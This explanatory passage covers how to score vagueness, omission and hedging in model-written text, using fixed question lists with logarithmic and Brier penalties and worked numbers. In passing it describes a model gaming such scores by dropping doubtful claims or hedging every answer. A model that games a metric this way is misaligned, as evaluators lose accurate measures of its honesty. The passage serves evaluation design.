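Vagueness, padding and omission are easier to score if the evaluator chooses the questions before the model writes anything. A text that says only "France" doesn't fully answer "Which city was she born in?", but the evaluator can still give partial credit by having a reader forecast the answer from the text. If the reader spreads the probability evenly over 20 French cities, the right city gets 5%, for a logarithmic penalty of 3.0. If the text didn't mention her birthplace, the reader might spread the probability evenly over 200 cities, for a penalty of 5.3. If the text said "probably Lyon", the reader took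 "probably" as 70% and Lyon was right, the penalty would be 0.36.

With a fixed list of questions, extra claims don't help unless they answer one of the questions, and omitted claims still count. Otherwise, a model could lower its average penalty by leaving out doubtful claims. In the 100-claim example, the average Brier penalty is 0.15 if the model gives its honest probabilities for all the claims, and 0.09 if it leaves out the 40 doubtful ones. With a fixed list, the evaluator also has to assign a penalty to those 40 questions, for example by scoring what a reader would believe without an answer.

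The same check is useful for faithfulness scores, which usually cover only the questions a model answers. In the 2024 study, models declined about 1% of questions with an ordinary prompt and 10% when told to hedge if unsure. Yona and colleagues left out the declined questions, so the scores for the two prompts cover slightly different sets of questions.

Fixed questions don't stop blanket hedging by themselves. A model could still put "probably" on every answer, so the evaluator also needs a score that penalizes hedges on true claims, as the logarithmic and Brier scores do. The questions also take work to write, and they cover only what the evaluator thought to ask. If a biography gives the right birthplace but invents a prison sentence, a list with no question about prison will miss the invention. Naming the points the questions cover in the request makes the coverage fairer, but it turns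 an open writing task into something more like a quiz. An evaluator can use the fixed list to compare models and separately check a sample of the other claims in each text to catch some of the errors the list misses.
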